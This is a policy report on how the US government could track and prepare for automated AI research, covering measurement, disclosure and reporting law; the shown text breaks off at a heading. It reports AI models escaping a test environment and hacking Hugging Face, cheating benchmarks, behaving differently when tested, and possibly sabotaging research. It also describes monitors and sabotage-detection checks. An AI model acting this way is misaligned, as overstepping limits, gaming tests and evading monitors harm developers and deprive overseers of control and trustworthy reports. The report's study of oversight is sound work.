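# How the US government could monitor and prepare for automated AI research

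## Automated AI research and why the government sees little of it

Automated AI research is any use of AI systems to speed up the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. It ranges from a programmer letting a model fix a bug in training code, to a company having models design and run experiments overnight, to full automation, in which AI systems run the whole research process without human researchers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in this sense. The paper followed a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society.

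Automated AI research is an old idea. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". A handful of private companies have now started on the work, and the US government has no regular way to find out how far they have got. These companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others.

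### One turn of the research cycle

AI research runs in a loop. A researcher has an idea, for example that a different mix of training data would make a model better at long proofs. Someone writes code to test it and runs the experiment on specialised chips in a data centre, which supply the computing power, or compute, that AI work needs. Researchers then read the results and decide what to try next. AI is used more in some of these steps than in others.

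Automation of AI research has gone furthest in coding. Toner and colleagues found that AI systems helped most with engineering tasks, especially coding, although they also cite a study in which AI tools slowed developers down. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Anthropic was reporting by June 2026 that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase.

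During experiments, models debug crashed systems and build the simulated environments in which later models train. One company employee told the CSET workshop that he had used internal tools to generate about a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made by hand. For analysis, developers now use language models to grade other models' output at very large scale, both to filter training data and to score solutions to problems.

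The remaining steps, the first and last, are having the idea and choosing the next experiment. Both require a skill researchers call research taste, and the evidence on it is thinner. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. With a similar time budget of five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. The comparison covered only one problem and two people, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

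Uneven progress across research skills makes it hard to warn of full automation in advance. Full automation requires AI systems that can set the direction of research, but Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for this skill or for generating ideas. They expect that there may be little data on either skill until shortly before full automation arrives. An outside observer could see coding scores rise for years and still not know whether full automation was close.

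### Internal deployment

Researchers at frontier AI developers often start using a new model while the public still has the previous one. A developer's use of a model inside the company is called internal deployment, and sometimes the model is never released at all. If automated research becomes a large part of a company's competitive edge, the company has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer, which widens the gap between the models it has and those outsiders can examine.

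Much of the US government's action on frontier models in 2026 took effect at release. Nolan describes two months of such interventions before the end of July, in which export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service for several weeks and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Then OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's account, one of the two models involved was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, so a check at release would not have caught it.

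State law covers somewhat more of what happens inside AI companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish risk frameworks that also apply to internally deployed models. But neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank for which Fist and colleagues wrote, judges that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Toner and colleagues add that the EU AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September.

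Officials and the public therefore depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Toner and colleagues explain why this information is incomplete. Companies have little incentive to collect the less obvious figures. The figures they do collect may be commercially sensitive, since how a company integrates AI into its research could be part of its competitive advantage. A company raising money may also prefer to share numbers that support what it tells investors.

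### Two routes to harm

The argument that secrecy about a research method concerns the government, and not just shareholders as it normally would, rests on two mechanisms. Toner and colleagues take both from *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025).

The first concern is that if AI accelerates AI research, dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner, and security teams, regulators and the companies' own executives will have less time to notice and act. The second is weaker oversight. Researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's models produce. As models take over more of the work, they leave behind fewer results that a person can read, and competition leaves people less time to read them. This makes a company less able to spot a fault in its next model, whether it arose by accident in training or an attacker planted it. Clymer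 and colleagues concluded that developers should rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research.

Fist and colleagues name three harms that these mechanisms could produce.

One risk is a jump in capabilities that favour attackers. Models can already help design working viral genomes, and they outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Whether a jump does damage depends on how fast defenders can respond, which differs by field. In cybersecurity, defenders with early access to a new model can use it to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers get the same tool. Defenders can't protect a population from an engineered virus in the same way, so lost time does more harm in biology.

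Another harm is loss of control, in which models act against their developers' intentions and the developers fail to stop them. The July break-in is some evidence that this could happen. In a more speculative version, a model with harmful tendencies is in charge of building its successor and weakens the new model's safeguards.

The last risk is concentration of power. A company whose internal models are far ahead of publicly available ones could gain large economic advantages, or an edge in cyber operations or persuasion. Fist and colleagues call these risks speculative and support them with historical cases, such as the Dutch East India Company's violent seizure of the nutmeg trade. These cases show that powerful companies have abused their power, but they can't be used to estimate whether automated research would give any company that much power.

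### The case for progress staying on trend

Much of this assumes that automation makes AI progress much faster, and there are serious reasons to doubt that. The clearest is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a share *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose AI does 80% of research work a hundred times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up about 4.8 times, and even infinite speed on that 80% would raise that only to 5 times. People would also stay closely involved, because they would still do the other 20%.

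Toner and colleagues describe two other ways the acceleration could fail to happen. In the "expanding pie" version, each round of automation reveals new kinds of work that only people can do, so humans remain central even though progress may be very fast. In the "fizzle" version, AI automates more and more of the research, but each further improvement takes more effort or compute than the last one freed up, and capabilities level off. Fist and colleagues accept that compute shortages and diminishing returns could keep even fully automated research from beating the present trend. They add that gains in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work.

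The measurements available in August 2026 did not settle the matter. Anthropic's own benchmarking placed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend line, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up. Better data may not settle it either, because participants at the CSET workshop kept finding that each camp could fit the other's evidence into its own view. If models were clumsy with a mouse and keyboard, one camp saw a deep limit, while the other blamed poor software that somebody would soon fix. If models took over more tasks, the first camp thought the easy tasks were running out, and the second took the same change as a sign of momentum.

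The sceptical case is stronger against the first mechanism, faster progress, than against the second, the loss of direct human oversight. If bottlenecks keep progress on trend, dangerous capabilities will arrive no sooner than people already expect. But even if research continued at today's pace, full automation would leave nobody overseeing it first-hand. The sceptics' best reply is that the same bottlenecks make full automation unlikely. They may well be right, but their forecast concerns the steps of the research cycle for which the evidence is weakest.

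### The July letter and IFP's response

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun human understanding and control, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

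Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. It had 1,224 signatories when Mowshowitz wrote and 1,324 at the start of August (Willison, 2026). An informal tally on the evening of publication put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, so the letter is better evidence of what senior researchers think than of what whole workforces think. The timing helped the letter, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week earlier. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman afterwards said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

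The letter is a few short paragraphs long and contains almost no argument. Fist and colleagues tried to supply one in a report with 23 recommendations, which IFP published on 6 August. They split the letter into three claims: that companies are close to full automation, that it would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good response. Pacing here means deliberately limiting the speed of some automated AI research once a stated risk threshold is passed. They found some empirical support for the first claim. They concluded that the other two rest more on qualitative reasoning, but they could not rule them out. Their report and CSET's are not fully independent, since Saif Khan helped to lead both.

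Their case for acting anyway has a political half as well as a technical one. If serious harm appears and officials have no plan, public pressure may produce crude measures, and they cite a recent proposal to ban new AI data centres. To choose among measures while the facts remain uncertain, they propose five criteria. A measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
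2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
5. avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

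The third criterion matters most because it replaces a dispute over forecasts, which nobody can settle at present, with a question about costs, which people can at least estimate. A government laboratory that can test models for hacking ability is useful whether or not an intelligence explosion ever comes. But cheap measures may be far too small if the pessimists are right. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism Mowshowitz reprinted, thinks that even the letter played down the danger. He says experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is nearer 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers would immediately close a bridge that had such odds of collapsing. A reader who accepts his numbers will find the five criteria much too cautious about cost.

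### Four kinds of measure, and who would carry them out

The 23 recommendations fall into four broad groups. Some would give the government information about automated research at home and abroad. Some would build capacity, meaning staff, money and plans. Some would fund technology, chiefly compute verification (technical means of showing an outside party how chips are used without revealing the work) and defences against AI-enabled attacks. The rest concern leverage, through export controls, protection against theft and other measures that keep the United States ahead of foreign competitors and give it bargaining power.

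Each of the four depends on the others. A company's confidential report on its internal models achieves nothing if the agency receiving it has no engineers to read it. Engineers, in turn, cannot set a sensible risk threshold without figures from inside the companies. A limit that binds only American companies favours their Chinese rivals, which is why the signatories wanted an international effort. Neither government is likely to trust an international agreement unless it can check the other's compliance. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn that without better verification "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Leverage gives the government time to do all this, but export controls work only if somebody has information about where the chips went.

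Most of the proposals rely on one small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established as CAISI in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as "pro-innovation". In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported. By late October the office had a matching name, shown on its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though CAISI remains the more familiar abbreviation.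 The office also leads a taskforce on national security testing that had members from more than ten agencies in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The White House and Congress oversee the agencies. In the White House, a new Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend a federal response, and in Congress, Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The table lists the main bodies and their roles.

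| Body | Part it plays |
|---|---|
| Congress | Writes reporting duties into law and sets agency budgets |
| White House | Directs the agencies and divides the work among them |
| CAISI | Tests AI models and develops guidelines with their developers |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Sets measurement standards; CAISI's parent body |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Runs export controls, including those on AI chips |
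| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts foreign communications and advises on securing networks |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Gathers intelligence on AI development abroad |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Counters foreign spying on US companies |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators resist cyberattacks |
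| Department of War (formerly Defense) | Works on security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Department of Energy | Runs the national laboratories and works with CAISI on testing |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and National Science Foundation (NSF) | Fund research, potentially including verification technology |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice (DOJ) | Enforce competition law and could act against the copying of US models |
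| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Manages biological risks to public health |
| Treasury | Handles risks to the financial system |

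## What to measure inside AI companies

In 2026, three groups published lists of what to measure. Toner and colleagues' list, published in January, marked the indicators that looked easiest to collect and most valuable. In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues) proposed 14 metrics and assessed how feasible and how sensitive each one is. In August, the Institute for Progress named five categories of information: general AI capabilities and the science behind them, capabilities in AI research itself, each company's own use of automation, its risk management and incidents, and its "model behavior specifications", which describe the values and rules a company trains its models to follow.

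The lists overlap a good deal but differ in emphasis. CSET's list mostly concerns how far automation has gone. Chan and colleagues add measures of whether people can still oversee the research. IFP also wants to know where progress comes from, such as how much comes from training models on problems with checkable answers, a contribution that outsiders understand poorly.

Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric tracks automation well. A rise in both AI's role in major decisions and the defects in its work would be more worrying than either rise alone. The table sorts their metrics into five groups and gives their ratings.

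| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| | AI compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Work delegated | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
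| | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | What AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Compute and staff | Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| | Division of compute between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| | Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Quality of oversight | Share of planted sabotage that checks catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
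| | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Incidents | Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

Most of the measures that are easy to collect and fairly harmless to publish are test scores and staff opinions. Officials would learn the most about what happens inside a company from measures such as AI's part in major decisions, but these are harder to collect or more sensitive.

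### Capability tests

Outsiders can run many capability tests, at least on released models. A tester gives a model tasks from AI research, such as fixing a bug or repeating a published experiment, and scores the results. Toner and colleagues rank these tasks in four levels, from lowest to highest: software and hardware engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and strategy and leadership. Because there are no tests for the top two levels, they suggest timing how quickly models move from one level to the next as a partial substitute.

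Benchmarks quickly become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish a good model from a better one. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

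The time horizon is meant to stay useful for longer. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. According to Anthropic, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure.

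The horizon's measured growth rate depends on the start date. IFP cites a doubling time of about seven months, which is roughly the rate since 2019, while METR's January data gave 89 days for the period since 2024. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. When Chan and colleagues wrote, the most advanced model had a horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes at 80% success. A model that fails half its day-long tasks may still save a researcher time, but someone has to identify the failures.

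Cheating makes the number even less certain. A model can sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Counting these runs as failures may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting them as passes credits the model with tasks it never did. In June 2026, METR got three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

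Even an accurate horizon is based mostly on tidy tasks. Toner and colleagues call a task "messy" if its instructions are imprecise, if it requires a lot of context or interaction with other people, or if success is hard to measure. Much real research is messy, but current tests include few such tasks. IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. That forecast assumes that present trends will continue in work the tests hardly cover.

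Two further measures come closer to actual research. One is a trial that gives the same tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. If the mixed teams do best, people are still adding something. These trials need expensive experts, though, and their results are hard to compare over time. The other measure is compute efficiency, which doubles if a company needs half as much compute as last year to reach the same score. A large, sustained rise could be a sign that AI is finding improvements faster.

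But efficiency can also rise because a company trains bigger models. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of two model designs in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Someone who saw only the second figure might credit automated research with a gain that came from scale.

Only the company can run these tests on its unreleased models, unless it gives outsiders access. Toner and colleagues therefore list the gap between a company's internal and public models as a separate indicator, and consider it one of the easier ones to collect.

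### How much work companies delegate

Capability tests measure what AI could do. An official who wants to know what it actually does needs information that only the companies have: code histories, agent logs, approval forms and staff impressions.

The easiest method is to ask researchers how much time AI saves them and whether it could replace a new junior colleague. Researchers may overestimate the benefit while a tool is new and underestimate it once they are used to it. They may also stop thinking of a task as part of their job once AI does it, so the survey would not capture that gain.

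In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on such a survey to argue that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's tests of model autonomy had already become saturated. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It cited the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, as well as earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR's full review also noted that one respondent had never directly answered the question on which the conclusion depended.

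Chan and colleagues propose less subjective methods. Software could classify what researchers have on their screens and record how their time shifts from writing code to instructing AI and checking its output, though employees may object to the surveillance. Companies could attach a short form to the approval of each large training run to record whether AI suggested the options, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. They could also list what their AI agents may do without approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run, but the list may not match practice if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

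Anthropic published the most detailed figure of this kind, its "R&D Automation Index", on 17 September 2026. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes the index as one of three measurements that help communicate the pace of AI development. The other two cover the oversight of AI agents and the division of compute. The index uses an automation scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI has no part in a task. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no human in the loop.

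According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

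Anthropic's models graded work that Anthropic's models had done. Using a separate grader helps only if it doesn't share the first model's blind spots. The index also counts work above a threshold, which can exaggerate a change. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past it by August. Any such index also depends on which tasks it lists and how it weights them, since a quick bug fix and a month-long project could each be one entry. Epoch AI has published its own list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for automation. It calls the list a first attempt and asks readers to point out missing or wrongly described tasks.

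On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that people had intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The system may well be useful at that level of reliability, much as a human intern is. OpenAI's milestone and Anthropic's 26% are based on different definitions and data, so nobody can use them to work out which company has automated more.

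### Why the share of code is not a speed-up

The figure companies quote most often is the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's statement that AI generated 50% of new code at Google, and Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code at over 80% in May 2026. An 80% share does not necessarily mean that research goes about five times as fast.

Amdahl's law shows why that is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 40% of research time and AI does 80% of the coding instantly. That saves 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 of the original time. The other 0.68 remains, so research becomes at most 1 / 0.68 = 1.47 times as fast. If AI did all of the coding instantly, the limit would rise to 1 / 0.60 = 1.67 times.

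Checking the code reduces the gain further. If people have to spend an extra tenth of the original research time on review, the speed-up in the first case falls to 1 / 0.78, or 1.28 times. Human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The calculation treats 80% of the code as 80% of the coding time, although AI may be writing the parts that took people the least time. It also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, so it misses the benefit if AI lets them run useful experiments that they would never have bothered to program by hand.

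Anthropic's estimate is consistent with the gap between code and speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast. Doubling matters because the company ties a risk threshold to it. A smaller speed-up can still be serious. At 1.47 times the usual speed, a year's work takes about eight months, and METR criticized the February report partly for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation.

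If automation were already speeding up AI progress a great deal, models should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is a rough independent check. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is faster than in the years before 2024, but the rate has been roughly steady since. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% over the same period. Anthropic's own benchmarking of its Mythos models is the main evidence that progress has sped up.

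There are several ways to reconcile a steep rise in automation with a steady trend in capabilities. Anthropic's index may overstate the rise in automation. The effect on capabilities may come later, since a model released in September depends on research from months before. Or AI may be doing more of the work just as further progress gets harder, so that automation maintains the pace of progress without increasing it.

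Chan and colleagues explain why the steady trend is only weak reassurance. AI could do nearly all the research while one remaining human activity, such as choosing the overall direction, limits the pace of progress. The metrics would then show high automation and no acceleration. If AI took over that last activity, the metrics would barely move, yet progress could speed up dramatically. They add that many of their metrics lag behind events, so there may be little time to respond once the figures look alarming.

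### Compute, money and staff

Finance and personnel departments already hold much of the data in this group, because companies need it to run the business. Chan and colleagues expect frontier developers to track compute meticulously to control costs. The useful figure is the split between training, experiments, customers' use of models and the company's own use. If AI agents are taking over research, the company's own use should grow relative to customers' use. Comparing the two helps to separate automation from ordinary company growth, although a surge in customer demand could hide the change.

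Toner and colleagues suggest a finer measure, which compares the compute used for experiments that people designed with the compute used for those that AI designed. This would show how much managers trust AI's research taste, the skill about which there is the least other evidence. A company would first have to label each experiment, and the right label would often be debatable, because a person may choose the question and a model may decide everything else.

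Money offers a simpler measure. The capital share of research spending is

compute costs for research / total research spending × 100.

The capital share should rise as AI replaces paid human work, but it can also rise for other reasons. A hypothetical company that spends $3 billion on compute for research and $1 billion on staff, with no other costs, has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its compute budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 86%, even if every researcher does the same work as before. A rise in chip prices would have a similar effect.

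Headcount can mislead in the other direction. Staff numbers could hold steady or grow until shortly before full automation, because people tend to become more valuable while AI still needs them for some steps. Companies may instead employ fewer researchers if a few with AI can do what a large team once did. Toner and colleagues add that a company might sideline its researchers before it changes its hiring. Changes in the mix of staff could still be a clue. For example, a company that lays off junior engineers while it hires research scientists may expect AI to take over engineering first. Outsiders can estimate some of this from LinkedIn profiles, but they can't see how performance or pay varies within a team. That variation might show whether a few heavy users of AI are outperforming their colleagues.

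Companies could also report how much of their compute goes to safety research. Safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time while needing less compute than training a frontier model. The figures also cover only one week, so one large training run could change them.

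Automation may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in safety is harder to measure and so may be harder to automate. Chan and colleagues want companies to track the two separately, and OpenAI has written that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities.

### Oversight and incidents

Chan and colleagues define oversight of research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, since AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them more continuously than employees would ever accept. It could also widen the gap by producing more work than people can check while they lose the hands-on knowledge they need to check it.

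One way to measure the gap is to take a random sample of AI-generated code and analyses and count the defects, recording who reviewed each item and when each defect was found. Companies would have to track which parts AI wrote and use a common definition of a defect. Defining a defect is fairly easy for code, but scientists can disagree for years about whether an analysis is flawed. The count may also be biased, because existing checks may catch human mistakes better than the kinds that AI makes.

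A company can test its checks by instructing a model to sabotage experiments in a copy of its research environment and recording how often the checks catch it. This detection rate doesn't measure how often models would attempt sabotage without being told to. Tests for misaligned behaviour are meant to estimate this, but frontier models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, so the results may underestimate how often models would misbehave.

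According to Anthropic's September figures, reported by Raj, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked the action in about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000 times. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. People saw about 50 of those each week, or roughly one in 2,000.

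The rate of blocked actions may be low because the agents rarely do anything dangerous, or because the monitor misses most of the dangerous actions. Planting sabotage and measuring how often the monitor detects it would help to tell these apart. One blocked action in 47,000 is reassuring if the monitor catches nearly everything and worrying if it catches a tenth. An official who could ask for only one extra figure might well ask for this detection rate.

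Chan and colleagues propose that companies record each incident in which an AI system tries to subvert real research, for example by putting a hidden flaw into production code, manipulating test results or concealing its own misbehaviour. Companies would also note how staff found the attempt, how severe it was and whether the system appeared to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions. These two cases are hard to tell apart, and a model's explanation of its own actions may be misleading.

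The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. A developer with good monitoring may report more incidents than a careless rival, and would then look worse if journalists or investors ranked companies by the total. Descriptions of the incidents and their severity are therefore more useful than the number alone. IFP groups incidents with risk management because an official needs to know what a company promised to do and what it did, as well as what went wrong.

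### Publish the figures or report them in confidence

Anthropic published its index. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reported that the company also urged other leading developers to publish similar measurements. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the report in which Anthropic argued that "the public needs more information" while the world considers slowing frontier development. But companies have reasons to keep much of this data private. A competitor that knew how a company divided its compute could infer that company's strategy, resources and researchers' productivity. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing even the compute they used for initial training.

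The national-security objection is similar, except that the competitors are Chinese developers. If American companies published which training methods gave the largest gains for a given amount of compute, foreign companies could skip the experiments that had failed for the Americans. Reports of weaknesses in a company's monitoring could also help attackers.

IFP thinks these problems are manageable and generally favours public disclosure. It expects most frontier developers in the United States and China to know the general technical metrics already, so publishing them would do little to change who is ahead. It argues that the public interest in figures about particular companies outweighs their commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some breakthroughs, especially those that foreign companies don't yet know about, and accepts that some information should go only to the government.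 IFP also points out that openness was once normal in the industry. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training method and data in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute, data and design.

The reply is stronger for general metrics than for company figures. If every serious competitor already knows a scaling law, publishing it does little harm. Competitors don't already know how a company divides its compute, so publishing that could harm the company more. IFP asserts that the public interest outweighs this harm but doesn't try to weigh the two. The precedents also date from a time when the commercial stakes were much smaller.

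Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They name AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of compute and capital's share of spending as promising metrics. Totals would protect companies less if only four or five developers reported, because each could subtract its own figure and learn something about the others. Toner and colleagues raise the option of two tiers of reporting, with detailed figures for the government and more general ones for the public. That would address most of the commercial objection, but outside researchers would have to trust officials' interpretation of data the researchers could not check.

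Whoever receives the figures will need a way to verify them. Companies might, for instance, understate automation because they fear government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate results or run staff surveys themselves under a common procedure. A common procedure would also make it easier to compare companies, which currently define their tasks and levels differently.

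IFP asks Congress to legislate on disclosure about risk management, incidents and model behavior specifications. It does not recommend a legal mandate for the other three categories: general AI capabilities, capabilities in AI research and each company's use of automation. It says mandates for public disclosure should concentrate on risk management. Toner and colleagues give a fuller argument for caution. Workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally, and a strict legal duty could leave company lawyers deciding what officials hear. A law could also lock in today's metrics after they stop being useful, which is a real danger when benchmarks are saturated and an index is still a prototype.

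The case for a mandate is that under voluntary disclosure, companies choose whether to publish figures and in what form. Anthropic published its index soon after its chief executive had called for a coordinated slowdown, so the disclosure supported a position the company already held. A company that opposed such a slowdown would have less reason to publish figures showing a steep rise. Congress could reduce the risk of outdated metrics by requiring disclosure in general terms and letting an agency revise the list of metrics. But giving an agency that power might conflict with IFP's wish to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that others could misuse. For now, IFP would rely on employees to press their companies' leaders to publish the metrics, and on industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

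## Reporting duties in law

Under voluntary disclosure, each company decides what to tell officials. The companies' testing agreements with CAISI and the White House Accord of September 2026 are also voluntary. A law can require companies to disclose some information. By December 2026, California had such a law in force, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress had several bills before it but had passed none.

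### The 2024 federal survey

The federal government has required this kind of information once before. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. In late January 2024, the White House announced that Commerce had used the act to make developers report, especially on their safety tests, and disclose any computing cluster large enough to train such models.

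BIS ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed to make it regular, in a draft rule titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule would have applied to any company with a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations, or with a cluster that had fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, but real clusters run well below their maximum and would take longer.

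Each quarter, a company would have had to tell BIS about any such run or cluster that it had or planned to have within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about security, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. The company would have had 30 days to answer. But neither trigger depended on how a company did its research, including how much of it the company had handed to AI.

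The comment period closed in October 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and it never did. Critics also doubted that a law written for surveys of defence suppliers could support a permanent reporting system for AI companies. The proposed rule's threshold of 10^26 operations still appears in state laws and in proposals in Congress.

### What the states require

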